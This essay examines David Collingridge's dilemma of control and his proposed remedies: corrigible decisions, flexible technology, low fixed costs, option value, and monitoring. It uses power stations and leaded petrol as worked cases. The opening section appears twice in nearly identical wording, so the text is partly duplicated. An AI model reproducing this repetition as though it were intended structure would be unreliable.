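# David Collingridge's remedies for the dilemma of control: correctable decisions, flexible technology and choice under ignorance

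## The dilemma and why Collingridge stopped relying on prediction

David Collingridge was a scholar in the Technology Policy Unit at the University of Aston in Birmingham, active from the late 1970s to the early 1990s. He is best known for the dilemma of control, which later writers often call the Collingridge dilemma. The dilemma is that people can change a new technology easily while they do not yet know what harm it will do, but by the time they know, changing it has become expensive and slow.

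Four of his books matter most here. *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) states the dilemma and proposes ways out of it, and *Critical Decision Making* (1982) gives the philosophy behind those proposals. *Technology in the Policy Process* (1983) applies them to nuclear power, and *The Management of Scale* (1992) extends them to large technologies in general. The dilemma has become far more famous than the proposals. Genus and Stirling examined how it is used in research on responsible innovation, which studies how to steer science and technology towards social needs. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), they found that writers in this field often cite the dilemma but rarely engage with his arguments in depth.

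In his 1980 book, Collingridge wrote that during a technology's early stages, when people can still control it, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to warrant doing so; but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, takes the argument to start from two conditions for avoiding harm. Someone must know that the technology has, or will have, harmful effects, and someone must be able to change it to avoid them. The dilemma arises because people lack the knowledge early on and the ability later.

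Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it was easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the polluted air, the changes in social life or the harm from leaded petrol, which did not exist until the 1920s. Today the harms are plain but hard to remedy, because roads, fuel supply, housing and jobs have developed around the car. Collingridge called the 1908 situation the "prediction horn" of the dilemma and the present one the "control horn".

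Collingridge thought it was a mistake to count on better forecasting to solve the dilemma. Technology assessment, the practice of studying a technology's likely effects before it spreads, largely grew out of the hope that it could. "The future development of the technology cannot be foreseen in any detail", he wrote in 1980, because it depends on too many unknown factors. The kinds of hazard that have proved hardest to manage partly support his view. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, lists among them risks that work through newly identified causes and risks that depend on how people and governments respond to an innovation. For example, better engineering data in 1908 would not have revealed where commuters would choose to live in 1960.

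## The dilemma and why Collingridge stopped relying on prediction

David Collingridge was a scholar in the Technology Policy Unit at the University of Aston, in Birmingham. He was active from the late 1970s to the early 1990s and is best known for the dilemma of control, which later writers often call the Collingridge dilemma. The dilemma is that people can change a new technology easily while they do not yet know what harm it will do, but by the time they know, changing it has become expensive and slow.

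Four of his books matter most here. *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) states the dilemma and proposes ways out of it, and *Critical Decision Making* (1982) gives the philosophy behind those proposals. *Technology in the Policy Process* (1983) applies the proposals to nuclear power, and *The Management of Scale* (1992) extends them to large technologies in general. The dilemma is far better known than the proposals. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) found that writers on responsible innovation, which studies how to steer science and technology towards social needs, often cite the dilemma but seldom engage with his arguments in depth.

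In his 1980 book, Collingridge wrote that during a technology's early stages, when people can still control it, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to warrant doing so, but that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) begins its account of the argument with two conditions for avoiding harm: somebody must know that the technology has, or will have, harmful effects, and somebody must be able to change it to avoid them. The dilemma arises because people lack the knowledge early on and the power to change the technology later.

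Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it was easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the polluted air, the changes in social life or the lead in petrol, which refiners began adding only in the 1920s. Today the harms are plain but hard to remedy, because roads, fuel supply, housing and jobs have all grown up around the car. Collingridge called the situation of 1908 the "prediction horn" of the dilemma and the present one the "control horn".

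Collingridge thought better forecasting could not solve the dilemma, although technology assessment, the practice of studying a technology's likely effects before it spreads, largely grew out of the hope that it could. In his view, a technology's future depends on many factors that nobody knows at the start. Better engineering data about cars in 1908, for example, would not have revealed where commuters would choose to live in 1960. Later experience partly supports him. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, lists several kinds of hazard that have proved hardest to manage, including those that work through newly identified causes and those that depend on how people and governments respond to an innovation.

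Collingridge asked how a society could keep the power to change a technology after it had come into use. This was more promising than trying to predict harm, because people learn about a technology's harms mostly by using it, and they can't speed that up much. They lose the power to change it partly because of how they built it and what they allowed to depend on it. They can influence both at the start, while they still know little about the harm.

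Collingridge was less gloomy about his own dilemma than its fame suggests. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, argue that he questioned it himself. They identify three assumptions behind it, about time, knowledge and power: that development has an early and a late phase (Collingridge was not very specific about either), that the knowledge that matters is of future consequences, and that control comes from actors outside the technology, such as politicians. They doubt all three. They argue that much research now has a practical purpose from the outset, so people can debate its aims early even when they cannot forecast its results. In their reading, Collingridge came to a similar doubt by setting out how people ought to choose if they want a technology to stay controllable.

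Croy reads Collingridge more narrowly, as accepting the ignorance of the early years and trying to remedy only the loss of power that follows. On either reading, the dilemma describes what tends to happen when nobody has planned for mistakes, not a law of history. Liebert and Schmidt themselves think Collingridge hoped for too much. They want to work with the dilemma without expecting to eliminate it, and they warn that applying his criteria strictly might stop the development of new technologies altogether.

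### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Collingridge's case against prediction rests on a distinction between three conditions in which people choose.

In a decision under risk, the chooser can list the possible outcomes and knows how probable each is. Someone who decides whether to carry an umbrella in a town where he knows it rains on three days in ten is deciding under risk. Under uncertainty, the chooser can still list the outcomes but doesn't know their probabilities. He would face the same umbrella decision under uncertainty on his first morning in a country whose climate he doesn't know. Under ignorance, the chooser's list of outcomes is incomplete. A person who takes a job in a country she has never seen can think of some ways it might turn out, such as good pay or homesickness, but what matters most may be something she never considered.

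The standard theory of rational choice tells the chooser to maximise expected utility. For each action *a* she lists the possible states of the world, from 1 to *n*, gives each a probability *p*, and gives each combination of action and state a utility *u*, a number for how good or bad the result would be. Then she adds up:

EU(*a*) = *p*₁*u*(*a*,1) + *p*₂*u*(*a*,2) + … + *p*ₙ*u*(*a*,*n*)

Suppose carrying the umbrella is a nuisance with a utility of −1 whatever the weather, getting soaked has a utility of −10, and walking without the umbrella in the dry has a utility of 0. If the chance of rain is 0.3, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 0 = −3. Carrying it has an expected utility of −1, so she should carry it.

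If she doesn't know the probabilities, she can still compare the worst cases, −1 with the umbrella and −10 without it, and take the umbrella to be safe. Or she can follow the Bayesians, who treat probability as a person's degree of belief and revise it as evidence comes in. On their view, she only needs to ask whether she believes rain is more than 10 per cent likely, because at 10 per cent the two actions score the same.

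Ignorance damages a different part of the calculation. The sum runs over *n* states, but nobody knows what *n* is or which states belong on the list. The probabilities must add up to one, so if the chooser assigns all of the probability to outcomes she has thought of, none is left for the rest. She could add an entry called "something else", but she would then have to estimate the average value of outcomes she has not imagined. New evidence does not help much either, because Bayes's rule redistributes belief among the hypotheses already on the list and cannot add a new one. An analyst in 1908 could have refined his estimates of road deaths and horse dealers' lost trade year after year without foreseeing leaded petrol.

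Some later methods still use computers but no longer seek a single best forecast. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes Robust Decision Making, a method from the research organisation RAND in which analysts test a plan against many possible futures to find the conditions under which it fails. This helps a great deal under uncertainty but less under ignorance, because analysts can build the futures only from variables they have thought of.

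Croy objects that Collingridge used the word "ignorance" in two senses. In decision theory, it meant that the chooser cannot know all the possible future states of the world. Applied to actual technologies, it meant something weaker, that people cannot predict the consequences well enough to justify intervening. Croy thinks most technologies fall between complete ignorance and reliable forecasting. His example is the electric car in 1990. Nobody could foresee all its effects, but after eighty years of petrol cars people could foresee far more than they could in 1908, and Collingridge gave no rule for deciding when a technology counts as new. The objection is fair, and it weakens any claim that prediction is useless. It does less to defend the expected-utility calculation, because people who list the possibilities cannot tell whether they have left out a grave one.

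### Justificationism and the alternative from Popper

Collingridge argued that the search for a calculation, even an imperfect one, starts from a wrong idea of what makes a decision rational. According to this idea, which he called justificationism, a decision is rational only if the people who make it can show in advance that it is right. Expected-utility theory is one way to try to meet this requirement.

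He had worked out much of his case in his doctoral thesis at Aston, *The fallibilist theory of value and its application to decision making* (1979), and he began with values. People justify a value judgement by appealing to another, which needs support in turn. The regress stops only at a fundamental value that needs no support, and Collingridge held that no such value exists. Nearly all sets of value judgements also have factual consequences, so a newly discovered fact can always upset them. For example, someone who believes that any additive is good if it makes engines run better will have to reconsider on learning that one of them poisons children.

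The factual side of a decision is no easier to justify. According to the thesis, standard decision theories require more information than people facing real decisions generally have. Horner, who applies Collingridge's argument to the ethics of computing, adds the logical point that full information is only ever about the past, while a decision is about the future. Justificationism also affects how institutions behave. If only a fully justified decision counts as rational, officials who admit ignorance are admitting that they have no rational policy, and as Genus and Stirling observe, this creates strong pressure to play the ignorance down. Bayesian methods can make matters worse by converting ignorance into probabilities, which look like knowledge when presented in a table.

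A Bayesian would reply that the probabilities are meant only as degrees of belief, and that a consistent decision-maker is better off than an inconsistent one. Philosophers in the tradition Collingridge drew on still reject this defence. Albert (2018), in *Critical Rationalism and Decision Theory*, doubts that following Bayesian theory is in the decision-maker's interest. He is more favourable to the theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern devised for decisions under risk, which he connects with the view that probabilities are real tendencies in the world, like the tendency of a fair die to land on six about once in six throws. The objection, then, is to calculating with probabilities when no such tendency underlies them.

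This tradition is the critical rationalism of the philosopher of science Karl Popper (1902–1994). Popper opposed the view that, in the words of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, "only what can be proved by reason and/or experience should be accepted". He argued that no number of successful observations can prove a scientific theory, but a single conflicting observation can refute it. Scientists therefore do best to propose conjectures, try hard to refute them, and provisionally keep those that survive. This is fallibilism, the view that any belief may be mistaken and should stay open to criticism.

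*Critical Decision Making* extends fallibilism from beliefs to decisions, treating a decision as something like a hypothesis that experience may refute. The people who make it have to say what they expect from it, look out for signs that it is going wrong, listen to those who object, and change course when the objections hold. They do not have to prove beforehand that it is right. In the 1979 thesis, decisions are rational if people submit them to critical assessment, whether or not they "optimise some objective function". The thesis also calls for rules of method to keep every value judgement open to criticism, much as Popper had wanted rules to stop scientists from explaining away every failed prediction.

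People who give up forecasting can still reason about a technology's future. A later conference paper, *Nanoethics*, makes this point by separating the questions of whether something could, should and will happen. Collingridge's argument gives reason to doubt confident answers to the last question, but people can still ask what could go wrong and what they would want to do about it.

### What a refuted decision costs

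The comparison between decisions and hypotheses works well until a decision fails. A physicist whose conjecture fails a test drops it and tries another. The test may have been expensive, as tests with particle accelerators are, but it would have cost the same had the conjecture passed. An electricity authority that finds it has built the wrong power station spent the money years before it had any evidence of how the station would perform. It cannot put the reactor or boilers to another use, its customers have come to rely on the output, and a replacement will take years more to build. The failure itself is therefore expensive, and other people pay much of the cost.

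Miller (2007), a philosopher at Warwick who defends Popper's position, makes the same distinction in *Critical Rationalism in Theory and Practice*. He says that false conjectures mostly do little harm because people can eliminate them, whereas mistakes in practical affairs are harder to get rid of and some are irreversible. Popper recommended bold conjectures in science because they are easy to refute if they are false, but applying this advice literally to policy would mean choosing the most daring project available. For practical affairs, Miller instead recommends a piecemeal approach, with proposals whose unwanted consequences people can undo. He holds that "theoretical audacity and practical caution serve identical purposes", since each makes it easier to get rid of errors. Collingridge's thesis had already asked for both value judgements that are universal and precise, so that facts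 can easily refute them, and decisions that people can easily reverse.

Miller also concedes that critical rationalism has no well-developed account of practical decisions. His example is a choice between two headache remedies: aspirin, which has a good record, and mackerel and marmalade macaroons, which nobody has tried. Everyone would take the aspirin, but a strict follower of Popper cannot say that past success makes future success more likely, since Popper rejected that kind of justification. A government choosing between two power stations on the strength of their records would face the same problem. Collingridge's approach avoids part of it by comparing how bad the consequences would be if each option proved to be a mistake.

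Openness to criticism is not enough by itself. A government may monitor a power station carefully, publish the results, hear every objection, accept that the station was a mistake, and still keep it running for thirty years because closing it would cost too much. Criticism can make a difference only if people can still afford to change the decision when the criticism arrives. Collingridge's fallibilism therefore led him to look for decisions with what he called corrigibility, meaning that people can discover and correct a mistake quickly and cheaply.

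## What makes a decision easy to correct

Collingridge defined corrigibility in *The Social Control of Technology*. In the passage Croy quotes, a decision is highly corrigible when people can discover "quickly and cheaply" that it is mistaken, when it does little harm, and when they can correct it "quickly and at little expense".

Road repair illustrates the parts of this definition. Suppose a town council resurfaces its roads with a new asphalt that cracks in frost. The time of discovery is how long it takes anyone to notice, which may be one winter or five, and the cost of discovery is what the council may have to pay inspectors to find the cracks. Until the council acts, the cracks do damage by bursting tyres and causing accidents. The response time is how long a remedy needs to take effect, which here is the time needed to relay the roads. Relaying them also costs money. This is the control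 cost, which Collingridge, according to Genus and Stirling, defines as the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision.

A decision can do well on some of these and badly on others. If the asphalt is cheap to replace but the cracks stay hidden for fifteen years, the low control cost helps very little. The council can shorten the time to discovery by inspecting every week, but then it pays for inspections whether or not anything is wrong. (AI researchers later used "corrigible" differently, for an artificial agent that accepts correction from the people responsible for it.)

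### Controllability, flexibility and insensitivity to error

Collingridge stated his advice for deciding under ignorance in three ways: make decisions that are easy to correct, choose systems that are easy to control, and keep future options open. He called these "equivalent", but they overlap without describing the same thing, so it helps to distinguish them.

Controllability is how effectively, cheaply and quickly society can redirect a technology's development. Genus and Stirling point out that this goes beyond correcting particular errors. A council can correct a poor choice of asphalt by relaying its cracked roads, but the town will still depend on cars, and road transport as a whole will remain hard to control.

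*Critical Decision Making* describes control in more abstract terms. A controller steers a system through its surroundings by adjusting a few variables. He learns from signals how the system is behaving, and each adjustment takes time to work. He can't predict how well the system will do because he doesn't know what it will meet, so he can choose between two systems only by what he knows of the systems themselves. Similarly, a captain in fog may not know what lies ahead, but she can know which of two ships turns faster.

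Flexibility is the degree to which a decision leaves other options open. Unlike corrigibility, it is useful even when nobody has made a mistake. A council that leases its buses can switch to trams if they become cheaper, even if buses were a sensible choice at the time. Genus and Stirling give the example of a system of many small units, which leaves far more options open than a few very large units that need specialised and expensive infrastructure. The drawback of small units is the loss of economies of scale.

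A choice is insensitive to error if choosing wrongly would, in Collingridge's words, "make little difference to the final pay-off" compared with the correct choice. A householder who buys a water tank slightly too big for her family has made a mistake of this kind, but she doesn't need to correct it.

People often can't estimate the control cost when they decide, because they don't know what they will need to remedy. Collingridge's rule for this situation was to prefer options with low fixed costs. A fixed cost is money the owner commits however things turn out, such as the price of a dam. The owner can stop paying a variable cost, such as the price of fuel, by shutting the plant. If most of the cost is variable, abandoning a mistake wastes relatively little money.

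### One large power station or ten small ones

An invented example shows how these properties work together. An electricity authority forecasts that it will need 2,000 megawatts (MW) of new capacity. It can order a single 2,000 MW station for £2,000m, or 200 MW units one at a time for £220m each. If the forecast is right, it will need ten of the small units, which will cost £2,200m in total, £200m more than the large station.

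Suppose customers turn out to need only 600 MW, and the authority notices this after ordering four small units. It stops there, having spent £880m instead of the £2,000m that the large station would have cost.

The small units are more flexible because the authority can stop or buy something else after each order. They are also less sensitive to error. If the forecast is wrong, the best choice in hindsight is three small units for £660m. The small-unit plan costs £220m more than that, and the large station costs £1,340m more. If the forecast is right, the large station is the best choice, and the small-unit plan costs £200m more.

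Someone willing to use probabilities can go further. Choosing the large station saves £200m if the forecast is right and loses £1,120m if it is wrong. The large station is therefore the better bet only if the authority is more than about 85 per cent sure of its forecast (1,120 ÷ 1,320). This figure depends heavily on how soon the authority notices its mistake:

| Small units ordered before the authority notices | Cost of small units | Saving compared with the large station | Confidence in the forecast needed to choose the large station |
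|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £660m | £1,340m | 87% |
| 4 | £880m | £1,120m | 85% |
| 6 | £1,320m | £680m | 77% |
| 8 | £1,760m | £240m | 55% |
| 10 | £2,200m | none (£200m dearer) | none: the large station is always cheaper |

An authority that buys small units and then ignores demand gets nothing for its extra £200m. Small units let the authority correct a mistake cheaply, but only if someone looks for the mistake and is willing to act on it.

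### The Bayesian reply

Collingridge would have said that the authority cannot answer the 85 per cent question, because if it is ignorant of what might happen to demand, it has no basis for saying it is 80 per cent sure of its forecast rather than 90.

A Bayesian can reply that ordinary decision theory provides a good argument for the small units, without any special theory of corrigibility. If the forecast is wrong, the ability to stop after four orders saves £1,320m, the difference between the cost of ten units and of four. If *p* is the authority's confidence in its forecast, this ability has an expected value of (1 − *p*) × £1,320m, and it costs the authority £200m. The authority should therefore buy it at 50 per cent confidence, when it is worth £660m, but not at 90 per cent, when it is worth only £132m.

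Economists had developed this idea several years before Collingridge's book. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis undervalues decisions that people can still change. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the argument for a piece of land that its owner can either preserve or develop, now or later. She cannot undo development. She doesn't yet know what each use will be worth in the second period, but she will know by the time it begins. If *P* and *D* are the second-period benefits of preserving and developing, and E stands for the expected value, the option value of leaving the land alone for now is:

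option value = E[max(*P*, *D*)] − max(E[*P*], E[*D*])

Suppose development will be worth 40, and preservation will be worth either 0 or 100 with equal probability. An owner who has to decide today would preserve, because the average of 50 is more than 40. If she can wait until she knows what preservation is worth, she can develop in the bad case and get 40, or preserve in the good case and get 100. That averages 70, so the option to wait is worth 20.

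Fisher shows that this value is never negative and does not depend on a dislike of risk. But waiting gains the owner nothing if she will know no more next year than she knows now. The OECD's account of the same idea likewise requires a chance to gather new information, as well as uncertainty and irreversibility.

Collingridge wanted people to learn by acting in small steps more than by waiting, but option theory covers that kind of learning too. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, describes a model by Roberts and Weitzman in which the early stages of a project reveal what the later ones will cost or earn. Starting a project can then make sense even if it looks like a loss overall. In Pindyck's illustration, a factory costs $1,200 and its expected revenue is worth only $1,100. The firm should still spend $50 to find out which way prices will move, because it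 can then build only if they will rise.

Economists have applied the theory to a choice much like the one between the power stations. *Choice of nuclear power investments under price uncertainty* (Gollier, Proult and colleagues, 2004) compares one 1,200 MW reactor with four 300 MW reactors built in sequence. In its model, the price of electricity moves randomly, with a volatility of 20 per cent a year, and the owner can stop after any unit. At a price of 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, the small reactors have an expected value of €442 per kilowatt, against €401 for the large one. The owner can also start building the small reactors sooner, when the price reaches 4.29 cents instead of 4.75.

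This shows that an analyst can put a price on flexibility, but it is weaker evidence about whether small reactors are worth a premium. The first small reactor produced electricity at 3.8 cents per kilowatt-hour and the next three at 2.5 cents, an average of about 2.8 cents, compared with 2.9 cents for the large reactor. An owner who built all four therefore paid no lasting premium for their small size, whereas the authority in the invented example pays 10 per cent more.

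### What remains in dispute

Both sides agree that it is often worth giving something up to keep a decision open. Even in standard economic theory, however, more flexibility is not always better. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the preference for flexibility holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but that it fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

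The deeper disagreement is about the list of possible outcomes, because Collingridge was worried about outcomes that nobody had listed. In Fisher's model, the owner doesn't know what the land will be worth, but she knows the possible values and their probabilities. Gollier and colleagues treat the future price of electricity as unknown but assume they know how widely it varies. In both cases, learning means finding out which of the listed possibilities has come true.

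MacGillivray and Pidgeon (2017) criticise the common argument that decision theory works only in "small worlds", where the chooser can set out all the relevant possibilities. They reply that simplifying assumptions can turn a large world into a small one, to which the full Bayesian method applies. This is true, but the result is reliable only if the simplification is. The power-station example includes only two levels of demand. If a design fault could also force the authority to close every station of that type, buying small units would cut the loss from £2,000m to £220m if the fault appeared in the first unit, but raise it to £2,200m if the fault appeared only after all ten were running. Adding this possibility changes both the authority's confidence in its plan and the 85 per cent threshold, because the threshold was calculated as if low demand were the only thing that could go wrong.

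The Bayesian has a good answer to this. Suppose the small units cost £300m each, so that all ten cost £1,000m more than the large station. Stopping after four would then save £800m, and the large station would be the better bet for anyone more than 44 per cent sure of the forecast. Collingridge accepted that "high flexibility is generally similarly expensive", but to say whether he would still recommend the small units, he needed some way to decide when flexibility was too expensive. Croy argues that a developer can't spend everything on detecting and correcting errors, so someone has to decide how much is enough, and the answer depends on how frequent and serious the errors are likely to be.

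Collingridge's approach therefore works best when the premium is small compared with the possible loss. At a premium of £200m, the authority only has to ask whether it is more than 85 per cent sure, and it can answer no if its past forecasts have often been badly wrong. This is still a judgement about probability, though a rough one. A rough judgement may not be enough at a premium of £1,000m, and Collingridge offered no better method.

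### When the properties conflict

In practice the properties can conflict, so they are not really equivalent, and a chooser who pursues one cannot count on getting the rest. Genus and Stirling acknowledge that the qualities Collingridge recommended are "sometimes contending".

A town that builds its flood wall a metre higher than the forecast requires is less sensitive to errors in the forecast, but it has spent more money on concrete that it cannot use for anything else. An electricity authority can shorten its response time by keeping spare plant ready, but this raises its fixed costs. Starting small usually limits the damage, but it can also delay the discovery of harm, because a side effect that strikes one patient in 10,000 will probably not appear in a trial of 500 people.

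Building in sequence can also be slow. In the comparison by Gollier and colleagues, the large reactor takes five years to build, while the four small ones take nine, even without a pause. That suits an owner who is worried about excess capacity, but not one who is worried about a shortage. Pindyck reports a 1961 model by Alan Manne of a firm that must always meet demand and can build more cheaply on a larger scale. Greater uncertainty about demand makes this firm add capacity in larger amounts. Uncertainty thus favours small units only if the authority can tolerate some risk of a shortage or can quickly get more power elsewhere.

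Croy doubts that "keep your options open" means very much. Every decision closes some options and opens others, and the number left is always practically infinite. People want to keep the desirable options, and they need some foresight to know which those are. A large power station, for example, rules out stopping at 600 MW but makes it possible to attract an aluminium smelter. Croy suggests "versatility" as a better word for having many useful options. His objection to counting options is right, but the authority can instead ask how much of its money and staff it could still put to another use, which is easier to answer.

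Urgency can also outweigh flexibility. Croy suggests that a less flexible approach could be at least as reasonable in cases such as the race to the moon and the search for a cure for AIDS. A slow programme that is easy to correct may lead to more deaths than a fast one that makes expensive mistakes. Collingridge's criteria address the consequences of being wrong but leave out the losses caused by delay.

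### Judging the cost of unknown mistakes

Croy's most serious objection is that Collingridge's advice requires foresight he said people lacked. To choose the most correctable option, people must compare what it would cost to discover and correct mistakes, and they can hardly do this without knowing what the mistakes might be. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, because nobody expected the pollution or had the means to measure it. Croy concludes that the advice is useless when a technology is new and people need it most. He thinks people who really know nothing might as well choose at random.

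Collingridge answered that people can judge a system's flexibility from the system alone, as a captain can judge how fast her ship turns. Croy replies that this does not show that the flexibility is worth its price. A ship that turns faster is worth paying for only if there is something to avoid, and the mistakes that flexibility would help correct may be rare or trivial.

The low-fixed-cost rule partly answers this objection. Before ordering anything, the authority can know that the first small unit puts £220m of its capital at risk and the large station £2,000m. Its capital losses can't exceed these amounts, whether the eventual problem is low demand, a faulty design or something nobody has imagined. So even if the authority can't predict anything about the outcomes, it has a reason not to choose at random. The rule doesn't determine how much extra to pay for the smaller commitment, but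 it clearly favours that commitment when the options cost about the same.

Low fixed costs don't limit the harm to anyone but the investor, and they don't help people discover a mistake sooner. Adding lead to petrol required far less capital than building a power station, but it exposed people to a poison for decades. Croy proposes, more modestly than Collingridge, that when people know little, they should pursue a variety of options and make sure that some of them are corrigible. This requires less foresight than finding the single most corrigible option, but it costs more than pursuing one option, and for a large enough project nobody may be able to afford a second.

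The rule also covers only what the chooser spends, and other people's spending can matter more. Someone who applied it to cars in 1908 would have found little to worry about. A small workshop could build them, and a dissatisfied owner could sell his car and go back to a horse. Changing course became expensive only later, because other people had built things that depended on cars.

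## Why mistakes persist, with nuclear power as the main case

A mistaken decision can last for decades because nobody notices the mistake or because, even after people notice it, they can't afford to undo it. Collingridge studied both problems, and nuclear power was his main example of the second.

### Monitoring technologies already in use

Once a technology is in use, somebody has to keep checking whether it was a mistake, which Collingridge called monitoring. Genus and Stirling explain that he wanted a continuing public debate about past decisions, which would sometimes lead people to reverse major commitments. A single inquiry before construction is not enough, because any judgement of a technology's flexibility remains provisional. He wanted the scrutiny to cover established technologies as well as new ones, and to continue for as long as debate was possible.

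The main obstacle is what Collingridge called dogmatism. People with a stake in an established technology shield it from criticism, which is easiest when scrutiny is light, secret or not independent. Experts often help them. In *The Management of Scale*, Collingridge complained that experts' work tended to be too optimistic and too technical, and to serve the large organisations and governments that paid for it.

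He also thought that administrative rules made experts' bias hard to discover. Some interests can pay for far more expertise than others, and officials may keep important facts secret. A few experts may also come to dominate a field. Genus and Stirling call this the Kehoe problem, after Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the environment in the 1930s. Kehoe was medical adviser to the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the lead additive for petrol. His findings set an incorrect threshold for safe exposure to lead.

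The industry began influencing the research before Kehoe came to dominate it. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, report that a chemist warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust would collect in busy streets. The Surgeon General asked General Motors whether it had considered the danger. Thomas Midgley, the company's chief chemist, replied that it had, though "no actual experimental data has been taken". General Motors then paid a government agency, the Bureau of Mines, to experiment on animals. The Ethyl Corporation required the bureau to write "ethyl" instead of "lead", even in internal letters, and to submit its drafts for approval.

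The bureau reported no risk to the public. Critics, including the dean of Harvard Medical School, objected that it had used too few animals for too short a time. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, refused to join the investigation because General Motors was funding it, and soon lost his contracts with the bureau and with Standard Oil. For several decades almost all the research came from the industry or from scientists it paid. Independent scientists did not show until the 1960s and 1970s that people's bodies contained hundreds of times more lead than before the industrial revolution.

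Needleman then studied the milk teeth of thousands of children. Mike Sutton writes in a history of leaded petrol for *Chemistry World* that children in areas with heavy traffic had up to five times as much lead in their teeth as children in leafy suburbs. The more exposed children also scored four points lower on IQ tests on average. When these results began to appear in 1979, the Lead Industries Association asked Congress to abandon or delay legislation. Needleman was therefore a party to the dispute he and Gee describe, although Midgley's admission comes from Midgley's own letter.

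Leaded petrol supports Collingridge's account of monitoring better than it supports his dilemma. In 1925, when it had barely reached the market, several experts predicted its harm quite accurately. Needleman and Gee quote Henderson's forecast that the poisoning would develop so slowly that almost every driver would be using leaded petrol by the time officials or the public noticed. An alcohol additive worked equally well, and experts judged it cleaner. In the early years, the lack of independent research and of a government willing to act on the warnings was a bigger problem than a lack of foresight. Children's blood lead fell quickly once governments phased out leaded petrol, but the phase-out began some fifty years after Henderson's warning.

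Collingridge knew the case of lead in petrol well, having supervised an Aston thesis on policy for it (McEvoy, 1979). In the acknowledgements, McEvoy thanks both a member of Ethyl's Brussels company and staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency.

### Experts as open advocates

Collingridge wanted a model of the expert's role "which can accommodate the fact that experts can be expected to disagree", rather than the neutral experts that the history of leaded petrol might suggest governments need. He saw nothing wrong with a scientist openly arguing for a policy. Decision-makers would hear experts from each side, much as a court does, and expect them to attack each other's evidence.

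He developed this view with Colin Reeve in *Science Speaks to Power* (1986). They argued that people examine scientific evidence too little when it supports a policy they already agree on. When they disagree about the policy, each side criticises the other's evidence so hard that the experts are unlikely to agree. Research on leaded petrol received too little scrutiny before the 1960s and was fiercely disputed afterwards. In *The Limits of Science for Policy*, Collingridge described a dispute in which workers cite scraps of evidence that an industrial chemical is poisonous and managers deny that it is. He suggested that this might not be very different from a dispute over farm subsidies.

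If experts can't settle a dispute, decision-makers can still ask what would happen if they believed the wrong side. An American official in 1925 could have chosen between lead and the alcohol additive without knowing whether Henderson was right. If he chose the alcohol additive and lead turned out to be harmless, the companies would lose some profit, but if he chose lead and it turned out to be harmful, millions of people would breathe in a poison.

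The same case shows a serious weakness in open advocacy. The Public Health Service held a one-day public conference on leaded petrol in 1925. Henderson testified against leaded petrol, but it went ahead. He had a good argument, but nobody paid for decades of research to match the industry's. Collingridge's remedy therefore needs repeated hearings and money for the weaker side. Genus and Stirling note that he gave no guidance on how to bring the people affected into such debates or ensure they had any influence. They add that scientists can be advocates only as long as they keep to the ordinary standards of scientific work.

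### Entrenchment and competition

A mistake that everyone can see may still survive because of entrenchment, the process by which other technologies, investments and habits come to depend on a technology. When enough people own cars, builders can put houses far from a railway. The families who move there need cars, so shops move to places with parking, and the town closes its tram line because few people use it. Each of these decisions is sensible given the earlier ones. But the control cost has risen, even if the cars are the same, because anyone who later wants to reduce driving has to change the houses, shops and trams together, which no single family or shopkeeper can do.

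Entrenchment is also political. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson emphasises the groups that form around a technology and have an interest in its continued use. They may oppose a change that would cost society as a whole very little.

Competition between firms, countries or blocs of countries also makes mistakes harder to correct. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge thought competition could reduce the number of options and make influential people less critical. Rivals who expect the same future compete to improve one technology and stop looking for alternatives. For example, General Motors was trying to catch up with Ford when it adopted the lead additive, which stopped the engine of its new Cadillac from knocking. Competition can also encourage firms to try something different, so this argument applies mainly when they are all pursuing the same technology.

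### The hedging circle

Electricity planning gave Collingridge an example of how guarding against one mistake can lead to another. He called it the hedging circle.

Planners don't know how much electricity people will want in ten years. They fear a shortage more than a surplus, so they forecast high. If their only choice is large power stations that take years to build, they have to order them early. When the stations open, they can produce more electricity than customers want. Most of the money is already spent, so the electricity authority would rather sell the extra power cheaply than leave the stations idle. Households then install electric heating and factories buy electric furnaces. As demand rises towards the forecast, the planners conclude that they were right. Their next forecast starts from a higher level, and more people now depend on electricity, so a shortage would do more damage.

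Some invented figures show how the circle tightens. Suppose a new station costs £2,000m, all of which is wasted if demand stays flat. If demand grows and the authority has not built the station, the shortage costs £6,000m more than building it would have. If *p* is the probability that demand will grow, building is the better bet when:

*p* × £6,000m > (1 − *p*) × £2,000m

Building another station is the better bet whenever *p* is above 25 per cent. Ten years later, homes and factories depend more heavily on electricity, and the same shortage would cost £18,000m. Building is now the better bet whenever *p* is above 10 per cent, so the planners can justify each new station with weaker evidence than the last.

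The calculation assumes that the authority must either build a large station now or suffer a shortage. Suppose it could instead wait to see whether demand grew, and then quickly install small generators and insulate houses. If these measures cost £1,000m more than having the large station ready, the large station would be the better bet only when *p* was above 67 per cent. Genus and Stirling likewise argue, without figures, that planners who count only the cost of failing to meet their forecast will wrongly conclude that expanding the existing system is safer than investing in decentralised supply or energy efficiency.

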